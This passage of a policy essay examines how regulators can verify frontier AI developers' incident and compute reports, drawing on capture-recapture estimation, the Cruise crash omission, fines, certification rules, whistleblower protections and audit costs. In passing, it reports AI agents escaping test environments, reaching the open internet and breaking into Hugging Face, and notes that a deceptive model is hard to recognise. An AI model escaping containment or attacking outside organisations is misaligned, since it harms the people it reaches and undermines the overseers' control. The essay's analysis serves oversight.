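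A regulator can look for unreported incidents by comparing the developer's reports with data-breach notices, complaints from website operators, researchers' findings and employees' disclosures. Public databases of AI incidents are less helpful than their size suggests. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports of harm but didn't track near misses, which make up most of the cases a regulator would want to hear about early.

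Matching lists requires a rule for what counts as one incident. Anthropic counted three, one for each organisation affected, but it could have counted six, one for each run, or just one, for the misconfigured connection. AISI declared one security incident that included 19 unsanctioned actions. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, but that doesn't mean there were 100 incidents. Counting each affected organisation separately would make matching easiest, provided the report also groups events with a common cause.

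### Estimating what nobody has found

Comparing two lists can also give an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark some fish and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose the example developer reported 20 incidents last year and outside researchers found 15, of which 6 were on both lists. The developer therefore reported 6 of the 15 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, the total is

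20 ÷ 0.4 = 50, or equivalently (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50.

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different incidents, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain unknown to the regulator. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 47, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 either way, though the total can't be below the 29 already known.

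The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident any more or less likely to be on the other. In practice the lists often influence each other.

| What happened | Reported | Found by outsiders | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 |
| Outsiders knew of 3 matches only from the developer's announcements, so the verifier removes them | 20 | 12 | 3 | 80 |
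| Outsiders ignored 5 incidents because the developer had already reported them, so the verifier adds them back | 20 | 20 | 11 | 36 |
| The verifier failed to recognise 2 matches | 20 | 15 | 8 | 38 |

The method underestimates the total when outsiders learn about incidents from the developer, because the two lists then overlap too much. It overestimates the total when outsiders look for things the developer hasn't disclosed, as investigative researchers tend to, because the overlap is then too small. A third list, such as complaints from victims, can help show which lists are linked.

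The method cannot count incidents that had no chance of appearing on either list. If the example developer also had 60 incidents that left no trace outside and that its own monitoring missed, the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 110. Serious, conspicuous incidents are also likely to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low.

These problems rule out a trustworthy estimate for OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, on 16 September, less than two weeks after outside researchers published the wiki episode. Transluce also traced two of the attacks it found to the group of agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The company's list and the researchers' lists had clearly influenced each other. A regulator could get a more reliable comparison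 by requiring developers to file their lists before it opened the outside reports.

Researchers have used this method to measure under-reporting of workplace injuries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates injuries from employers' own records. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched the Bureau's Michigan data for 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other state records. The Bureau's data missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses in the combined records. Using capture-recapture to include cases missing from all the records, they estimated that it missed up to 68%.

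The gap doesn't show that employers concealed two injuries in three, because some of it may come from differences in what each system counts and some from workers who never told their employers. But AI developers could easily miss or omit a similar share of their incidents, since a deceptive model is much harder to recognise than a broken arm. Injured workers also have a financial reason to file claims, which can reveal unreported injuries, and no comparable set of claims exists for AI incidents.

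### The fact that Cruise left out

A developer can also report an incident on time but leave out the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, described the collision but not the dragging.

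Cruise had video of the whole event, and its staff tried to show it to regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video. It also found that the staff hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full video, which it received on 13 October.

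The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon halted its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. These payments came to about $2.1 million, but losing the permits probably cost the company far more.

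A verifier has to compare the written account with the original record to catch an omission like this. List-matching and capture-recapture would have missed it, because the crash was on Cruise's list and everyone else's. California's law makes such comparisons harder for AI incidents because it requires only a short, plain description. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to get much more, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the developer took to detect the breach, and whether similar events had happened before. A developer should at least have to preserve the complete transcript and network logs of any incident it reports, and list them in the report so that an inspector can ask for them.

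### Does punishing incidents discourage reports?

Companies that expect a report to bring fines, lawsuits or bad publicity have a reason to file fewer reports, and they may also search less for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents because it searched 141,006 runs, and it now faces questions from the FTC and the European Commission, as does OpenAI. A competitor that never searched could truthfully say that it knew of no incidents. Arnold and Llerena argue that voluntary reporting similarly exposes candid companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. They also warn that companies will be tempted to skip thorough risk assessments if the law doesn't require them but makes the duty to report depend on the findings.

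Aviation partly solves the problem of unreported incidents by protecting people who report them. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others report safety problems. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise the pilot for it. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Aviation's model of confidential reporting suits AI near misses, such as an agent that finds an open internet connection and stops. Keeping the reports anonymous would be harder, because there are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and details of a test could easily identify the company. Confidentiality would therefore depend on who could read the report. Even if reports were kept from the public, organisations affected by an intrusion would still need to be told promptly.

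Protection also shouldn't cover concealment. Cruise was fined for what its reports omitted, not for the collision, and a regulator could likewise treat an AI developer leniently for a prompt, complete report and severely for a false or missing one. A developer would still be tempted to stay silent about an incident that would bring a heavy penalty even if reported honestly. For those incidents, the chance that a victim, a researcher or an employee will speak up has to be high enough to make silence riskier than reporting.

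A developer that searches thoroughly can look worse than others because it finds more incidents. Regulators can reduce this effect by asking every developer to report, alongside its incident count, how many runs it examined, what share of all its runs they made up, how it selected them and how many planted test cases its monitors caught. A developer that reports three incidents after searching 141,006 runs would then look better than one that reports none after searching a hundred.

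## Penalties, signed certifications and whistleblowers

Verification deters false reports only if lying costs a developer more than it gains. In the simplest model, misreporting pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a false filing is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because it lets the developer release a model earlier, and there is a 10% chance that someone will expose the lie. The penalty has to be at least $50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million to make lying unprofitable.

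### What a false filing costs now

| Law | Maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in sales | Expected cost at a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| EU, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million | 3.3% |

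In California, the expected cost of lying is one five-hundredth of the gain. The EU's fine grows with the company's sales, so it deters large developers best. For a developer with only $500 million in sales, the maximum EU fine would be €15 million, so a lie that gained it $50 million would still be profitable.

These are maximum fines, and a regulator will often impose less. Someone also has to prove the case before a detected lie leads to a fine. If half of the detected lies end in a penalty, the fine in the example has to double to $1 billion.

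The model also leaves out several costs that can be larger than the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued over false accounts. They estimated that reputational damage cost the companies more than 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their loss in market value was about the same as the legal penalties. A likely reason is that false accounts cheat investors, whom the company will need again, while pollution mostly harms people it doesn't do business with. A hidden training run or incident is closer to pollution than to false accounts, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the market to punish it.

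Courts can also order a company to stop a practice. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Bonta wants money and an order to end the risky testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

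On its title page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, not SB 53, the state's new AI law. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled consumer separately. At $2,500 each, 200,000 violations would produce the $500 million fine needed in the example, so this older consumer law could be a stronger deterrent than SB 53.

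Private groups can't sue for penalties under any of the three state AI laws, so four nonprofits have also used the Unfair Competition Law. They seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs under that law generally must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for an advocacy group.

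### Choosing whom to inspect

A regulator can also deter lies by raising the chance of detection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Suppose a regulator can thoroughly inspect two of ten developers each year, and an inspection exposes a false filing half the time. The regulator could choose both developers at random, choose the two with the most suspicious filings, such as a compute total just below a threshold, or choose one each way. The table is based on the assumption that a dishonest developer's filing would be among the two most suspicious 80% of the time and the most suspicious 60% of the time.

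| Selection | Chance of detecting an ordinary liar | Fine needed for a $50 million gain | Chance of detecting a liar that knows how to avoid suspicion | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 10% | $500 million | 10% | $500 million |
| Both by suspicion | 40% | $125 million | 0% | No fine is enough |
| One of each | 32% | $155 million | 5.6% | $900 million |

Choosing which developers to inspect based on suspicion works well until developers learn what looks suspicious. Some random inspections can also catch those who have learned to avoid suspicion, and they show the regulator how common misreporting is among developers that look honest. Because there are so few frontier developers, it is probably best to inspect all of them every year and choose at random which compute jobs, weeks and incident tickets to examine.

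The chance of detection also rises if inspectors can check earlier years. A lie with a 10% chance of being caught each year has a 65% chance of being caught over ten years, which would reduce the necessary fine to about $77 million. This is another reason to make developers keep their records for a decade.

A field experiment in Indonesia suggests that inspections reduce corruption but don't eliminate it. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects. Some randomly chosen villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly check their project, instead of the usual 4% chance. Missing spending fell from roughly 28% of the cost to about 20%. It didn't fall further in part because a bad audit didn't always lead to punishment.

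### The false-statement rules

| Law | False statements covered | Honest mistakes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, compliance with their own framework | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same, plus the statement of identity and ownership | The same exemption for statements about risk and the framework | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for the ownership statement |
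| Illinois | The same subjects as California | The same exemption | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Information that the European Commission requests from a provider of general-purpose models | Punishable if negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The good-faith exemption requires a statement to be both honest and reasonable. If a chief executive honestly repeats an engineer's false claim, whether the statement was reasonable should depend on whether anyone checked it. But the attorney general still has to reconstruct what executives knew and did, while the Commission can fine a company for carelessness alone.

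Legislators added California's exemption late in drafting. According to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same tenfold cut in New York, where the original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Neither state's original fines would have deterred the $50 million lie. Dropping the audits probably mattered more, because audits would have raised the chance of detection.

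California's law forbids every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes that the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones. A developer that understates its revenue to stay below $500 million therefore avoids both the heavier duties and the fines.

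If New York added a compute figure to its ownership statement, a false figure could, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, bring a fine of $1,000 a day, which is only $365,000 a year.

**Federal law.** The false-statement statute, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to the federal government about something material. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years, and the speaker doesn't have to be under oath. A court can also fine an offender up to twice its gain, which would be $100 million in the example. The statute covers only matters within federal jurisdiction, so it would apply to a lie told to the Federal Trade Commission but not normally to a report filed only with California. Prosecutors also have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

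### Facebook's €110 million answer

The European Commission has already fined a large technology company for giving it misleading information. When Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million. Facebook said the errors were unintentional.

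The Commission could fine Facebook without showing that the false answer changed its decision. It said it would have approved the purchase anyway, because its analysis had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. An AI regulator needs the same power, since it could rarely prove that one false compute figure caused any harm.

The fine was less impressive as a deterrent. It was about $122 million, or 0.6% of the $19 billion price Facebook had announced for WhatsApp. The legal maximum was 1% of Facebook's turnover for each of two violations, and Facebook paid roughly a fifth of that, partly because it had cooperated. The lie also came to light only because WhatsApp later publicly announced what Facebook had said it couldn't do, whereas a developer that hides a training run may never have to announce it.

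### Do signatures make reports more accurate?

Fines fall on the company, so the person who approves a false report may lose nothing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, makes a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify its reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, each report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and doing so willfully carries up to 20 years and $5 million.

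Convictions are hard to win. Richard Scrushy, former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rules. In 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

The evidence that certification improves accuracy is also weak. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of nearly 1,000 large companies to certify under oath that their companies' accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found little sign that investors cared which companies had certified. Hirtle (2006) studied 42 bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose when they certified. Banks, like AI developers, are hard for outsiders to assess, so certification might reveal more about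 them than about other companies. But both studies measured what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) came closer to measuring accuracy. They found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Act but did more to change their results through business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Certification was one of many changes at the time, so it may not have caused the improvement. An AI developer could adapt in the same way by publishing its synthetic dataset and legally leaving it out of the European total, instead of mislabelling the data.

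There is no good evidence for the popular idea that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. A 2012 paper reported this effect, but larger experiments didn't reproduce it, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found that some of its data were fabricated.

A signature is most likely to help if the signer has to describe specific checks. The example developer's head of computing could certify that the filing lists every job above 10^24 FLOP, that declared jobs account for all but a stated number of chip-hours, and that no one has changed the logs since the daily hashes went to the regulator. An executive would probably ask for evidence before signing that, and a prosecutor could more easily prove it false than a general assurance of accuracy. In Illinois the lead auditor must sign to certify the audit's results, according to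 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but that requirement doesn't make an executive certify the developer's records.

### Counting OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A false statement is easiest to prove when the company has promised something specific. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

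The allegation rests on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May to meet the law's requirements. The framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI's published documents gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The three releases should have produced 12 tiers, and a reader can confirm in an afternoon that the documents contain none.

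OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a large developer has to follow its framework and publish summaries of the risk assessments it makes under it. If OpenAI didn't assess loss of control, it seems to have broken its framework, and if it did, it should have published a summary. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its other tests amount to the promised assessment under a different name, and a court would have to compare the documents to decide.

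The possible fine is small, at most $3 million if each release counts as one violation and $12 million if each missing tier does.

California doesn't seem to have taken public action over the missing tiers by early December. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, but it concerned incidents involving the company's models. The November complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure came out only after the state had opened an investigation, whereas a nonprofit was able to count the tiers using public documents.

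### Who reveals fraud, and what rewards do

Employees may know about lies that leave no public trace. In a study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result.

Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. These suits are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere, though the industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that court rulings that made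 rewards more attractive in some parts of the country than in others led to more suits and a higher share of settlements, which suggests that the extra cases weren't mostly frivolous.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who exposed a false revenue figure given to investors might qualify. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000, which is little to someone risking a career at a frontier developer. In the earlier example, 10% of the EU's maximum fine would be $150 million. Low penalties therefore weaken deterrence both directly and by leaving little money for rewards.

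A lie is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 200 people know that a training run is missing from a filing, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If only five people know, the chance is 2.5%. In practice these chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence one another, but a large pre-training run will still be much harder to keep secret than one false label in a log.

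### Who falls outside California's protection

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and the Assembly committee's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors.

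| Person | What they might know | Protected by SB 53's own rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the safety team | Staff misclassified an incident | Yes |
| Engineer who runs the job scheduler | Someone labelled a training run as serving | Probably not |
| Accountant | The filing leaves out a cloud provider's bill | No |
| Contractor who tests models | An agent reached the open internet | No |

California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, gives the engineer and the accountant some protection. It covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. But it may not help with a misleading compute total, because California doesn't require that figure and misstating it may be legal.

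SB 53 protects covered employees only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. It doesn't list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a whistleblower who sues can get only an injunction and attorneys' fees. But once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the law requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

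Other places protect more people than California does. Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the state also amended its general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of violations of the AI law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects former employees and individual contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to violations of the Act, covers contractors, former workers and suppliers' staff. California could close much of the gap by protecting anyone who works on a developer's systems or records, whoever employs them.

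### Do heavy penalties produce vague filings?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. OpenAI would have avoided the Midas Project's allegation if its framework had said only that it "considers a range of risks". SB 53 is particularly open to this problem because it penalizes developers for departing from frameworks they write themselves. Raising the fine to $500 million would make a precise framework much riskier to publish.

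Evidence from company reports is more encouraging. American law protects companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found in *Carrot or Stick?* that companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. The threat of lawsuits may therefore encourage companies to give more detail when the law rewards them for it. SB 53 gives developers no comparable reward for a detailed framework.

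The objection applies mainly to documents whose contents the developer chooses. A developer has little room to be vague on a form with fields for total training compute, the counting rule and the margin of error, and the regulator can treat a blank as a failure to file. Heavy penalties are therefore suitable for reporting those numbers. The state should set minimum contents for frameworks before it raises the fines that apply to them. New York's law goes a little further than California's by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

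Penalties should also distinguish lies from mistakes. If a developer finds that it reported 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 1.02 × 10^26, a fine of 3% of turnover would discourage it from telling anyone. A regulator could charge little or nothing for errors that the developer corrects before an inspection begins, and keep the largest fines for altered records and knowing omissions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to make it stronger. A good first step would be clear filing requirements, so that developers know exactly which statements could lead to a fine.

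## Whether the cost of verification favours the largest developers

Keeping logs, hiring auditors and rerunning parts of a training run all cost money, and much of that cost is the same whatever the developer's size. If a verification programme cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% from one earning $50 billion. The smaller developer would have proportionally less left for chips and researchers, so rules meant to make the largest developers report honestly could increase their lead.

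Large developers can also influence what the programme has to include. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Those standards hardly exist for frontier AI, so the first companies audited and their auditors will help to write them. A standard written around a developer with a hundred compliance staff might require procedures that a developer with five can't carry out.

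Defenders of verification can reply that the laws already spare small companies. In Illinois, only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold have to hire an auditor, according to Latham & Watkins. Defenders can also argue that the cost is modest compared with that of frontier training. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on the example developer's chips costs nearly $140 million, so a $10 million verification programme adds about 7%. They can add that without checks, honest companies lose out to dishonest ones. If a false filing is worth $50 million, a dishonest company gains five times what the programme would have cost.

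The 7% will grow if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same. At a quarter of the price, the same run would cost $35 million and the programme would add 29% to that cost. Shumaker also warns in *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* that falling computing costs may bring more companies under the law.

The $10 million is an assumption. For the example developer, it would cover about $1.1 million of computing to test the records of its main pre-training run, about $0.8 million to rerun ten segments, and $8 million for 20 auditors, engineers and lawyers at $400,000 each. More demanding audits could cost much more. Brundage and colleagues call for research to make their two highest assurance levels cost-effective as well as technically feasible.

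### What section 404 cost small companies

The best evidence on what audits cost small companies comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers of public companies to assess their own financial controls. Most larger companies must also get an auditor's opinion on those controls. The main threshold for this additional requirement has been a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) of $75 million. Companies just above and just below the threshold are otherwise similar, so researchers can compare them to estimate what the requirement costs.

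*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) reports that Iliev (2010) found section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised audit fees by 98%. For companies of about the size Iliev studied, which typically paid $135,000 before the Act, that meant another $132,000 a year.

In a 2019 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, McCallen and colleagues examined whether the cost of the rule fell with practice, as its supporters had expected. They studied companies with floats of $25 million to $125 million. Between 2004 and 2015, companies that needed the auditor's opinion paid about 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones, and their overheads were about 25% higher. The premium shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned when regulators pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the extra work made the accounts more reliable.

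A more recent estimate is much lower. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The sample doesn't represent all public companies, and some had paid auditors for preparatory work the year before.

The burden clearly falls more heavily on small companies. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees for 2004 of 1.14% of revenue at the smallest companies and 0.13% at the largest. But the costs aren't entirely fixed. Ewens and colleagues found that section 404 costs rise roughly with a company's float to the power of 0.456, which means that a company 100 times larger pays

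100^0.456 ≈ 8.2 times as much.

If AI verification followed the same pattern with revenue, and the $500 million developer paid $10 million, the $50 billion developer would pay about $82 million, or 0.16% of its revenue. The smaller developer would still pay 12 times as large a share of its revenue as the larger one, compared with 100 times if both paid the same fixed cost.

Regulatory costs don't seem to have stopped many companies from going public. Ewens and colleagues estimated that removing every regulatory cost they measured would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. That difference accounts for only 7.4% of the fall in this chance since the 1990s.

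### Staying below a threshold

An exemption gives companies near the threshold a reason to stay small. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) compared companies still exempt from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with similar companies that had already crossed the $75 million threshold and couldn't easily go back, both before and after the Act. In a draft covering 6,946 yearly observations, they found that the Act made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the threshold a year later. These companies invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. They also published more bad news in the quarter that determined their status, which would have pushed down the share price.

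Ewens and colleagues found unusual clusters of companies with floats just below $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, but only in years when those thresholds applied. They estimated that some companies below the $75 million threshold would otherwise have had floats of up to $95 million. They concluded that companies mainly replaced shares with debt and didn't change their operations. This conclusion conflicts with Gao's finding on investment. Most companies stayed below a threshold for only a few years.

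The $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws probably won't stop many developers from growing. Suppose each extra dollar of sales adds 40 cents to a developer's profit. Avoiding a $10 million programme would then justify giving up at most

$10 million ÷ 0.40 = $25 million of sales.

Only a developer expecting revenue between $500 million and $525 million would consider giving up sales to stay below the threshold. If its revenue doubles every year, there is about a 7% chance that one of its yearly totals will fall in that range. But moving sales on paper is much cheaper than losing them. A developer could record only its own share of sales made through partners, or use a favourable definition of training compute to keep a model below 10^26 FLOP. Regulators should therefore examine the accounts of companies just below a threshold more closely than their growth.

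### Customers who prefer big suppliers

Regulation can also favour large companies through their customers. In May 2018, the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology companies more than 27,000 popular websites used in 2018 for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

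One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer of these vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most. A website might keep a large vendor because its service is better or because it seems legally safer. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, but the advertising market was still 6.3% more concentrated than before.

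That recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about them. Strict enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

A hospital choosing between two AI models could behave like these websites and buy from the developer with a well-known auditor's opinion. A small developer that was exempt from audit, and so had no such opinion, could lose the sale. It should therefore be able to volunteer for an audit. Exempt American public companies can already volunteer for the section 404 audit, and since 2020 a box in their annual reports has shown whether they had one. Two credit-rating representatives told GAO that a voluntary opinion would raise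 their confidence in a company's accounts, but a third said it might not affect the rating.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The companies in these audit studies are much smaller than frontier AI developers, so their percentage increases don't apply directly to those developers. At $2 per chip-hour, a year of chip time for the example developer's fleet would cost about $1.75 billion, and the $10 million programme is 0.6% of that. Access to chips will usually affect who can compete at the frontier far more than verification will. The cost of verification matters most to a company just reaching the frontier, which may have borrowed heavily to train its first large model and have little revenue.

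Gao and colleagues describe how small companies had to compete with large ones for scarce audit expertise when section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. A similar shortage is likely in AI, because even fewer people can audit a frontier developer, and the largest developers could hire most of them for years ahead. A regulator that assigns auditors could reserve some of their time for smaller companies.

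Regulators should be careful with developers' own estimates of what compliance costs. In an official survey of companies with public floats between $75 million and $250 million, the median reported cost of complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was $510,000 a year. Ewens and colleagues inferred a cost of $122,000 from how far companies went to avoid the rule. Part of the gap exists because their figure subtracts any benefit to the company and applies to a company near the bottom of that size range. But companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

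### Why leading developers support audits

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law. The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that audits were premature without certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is modest in scope.

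Companies don't usually welcome audits. Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, found that investors lobbied overwhelmingly for the law, while most of the corporate insiders and business groups that lobbied opposed it. AI developers' support for audits could mean that they expect audits to hurt their rivals more than themselves, or that they are worried about their technology.

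OpenAI's record fits both explanations. In August 2025 its head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to let compliance with international and federal AI safety frameworks satisfy state law (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability for catastrophic harm, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI later said that its blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never backed the liability shield.

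After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. In September, OpenAI backed a bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, and called for mandatory national rules (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

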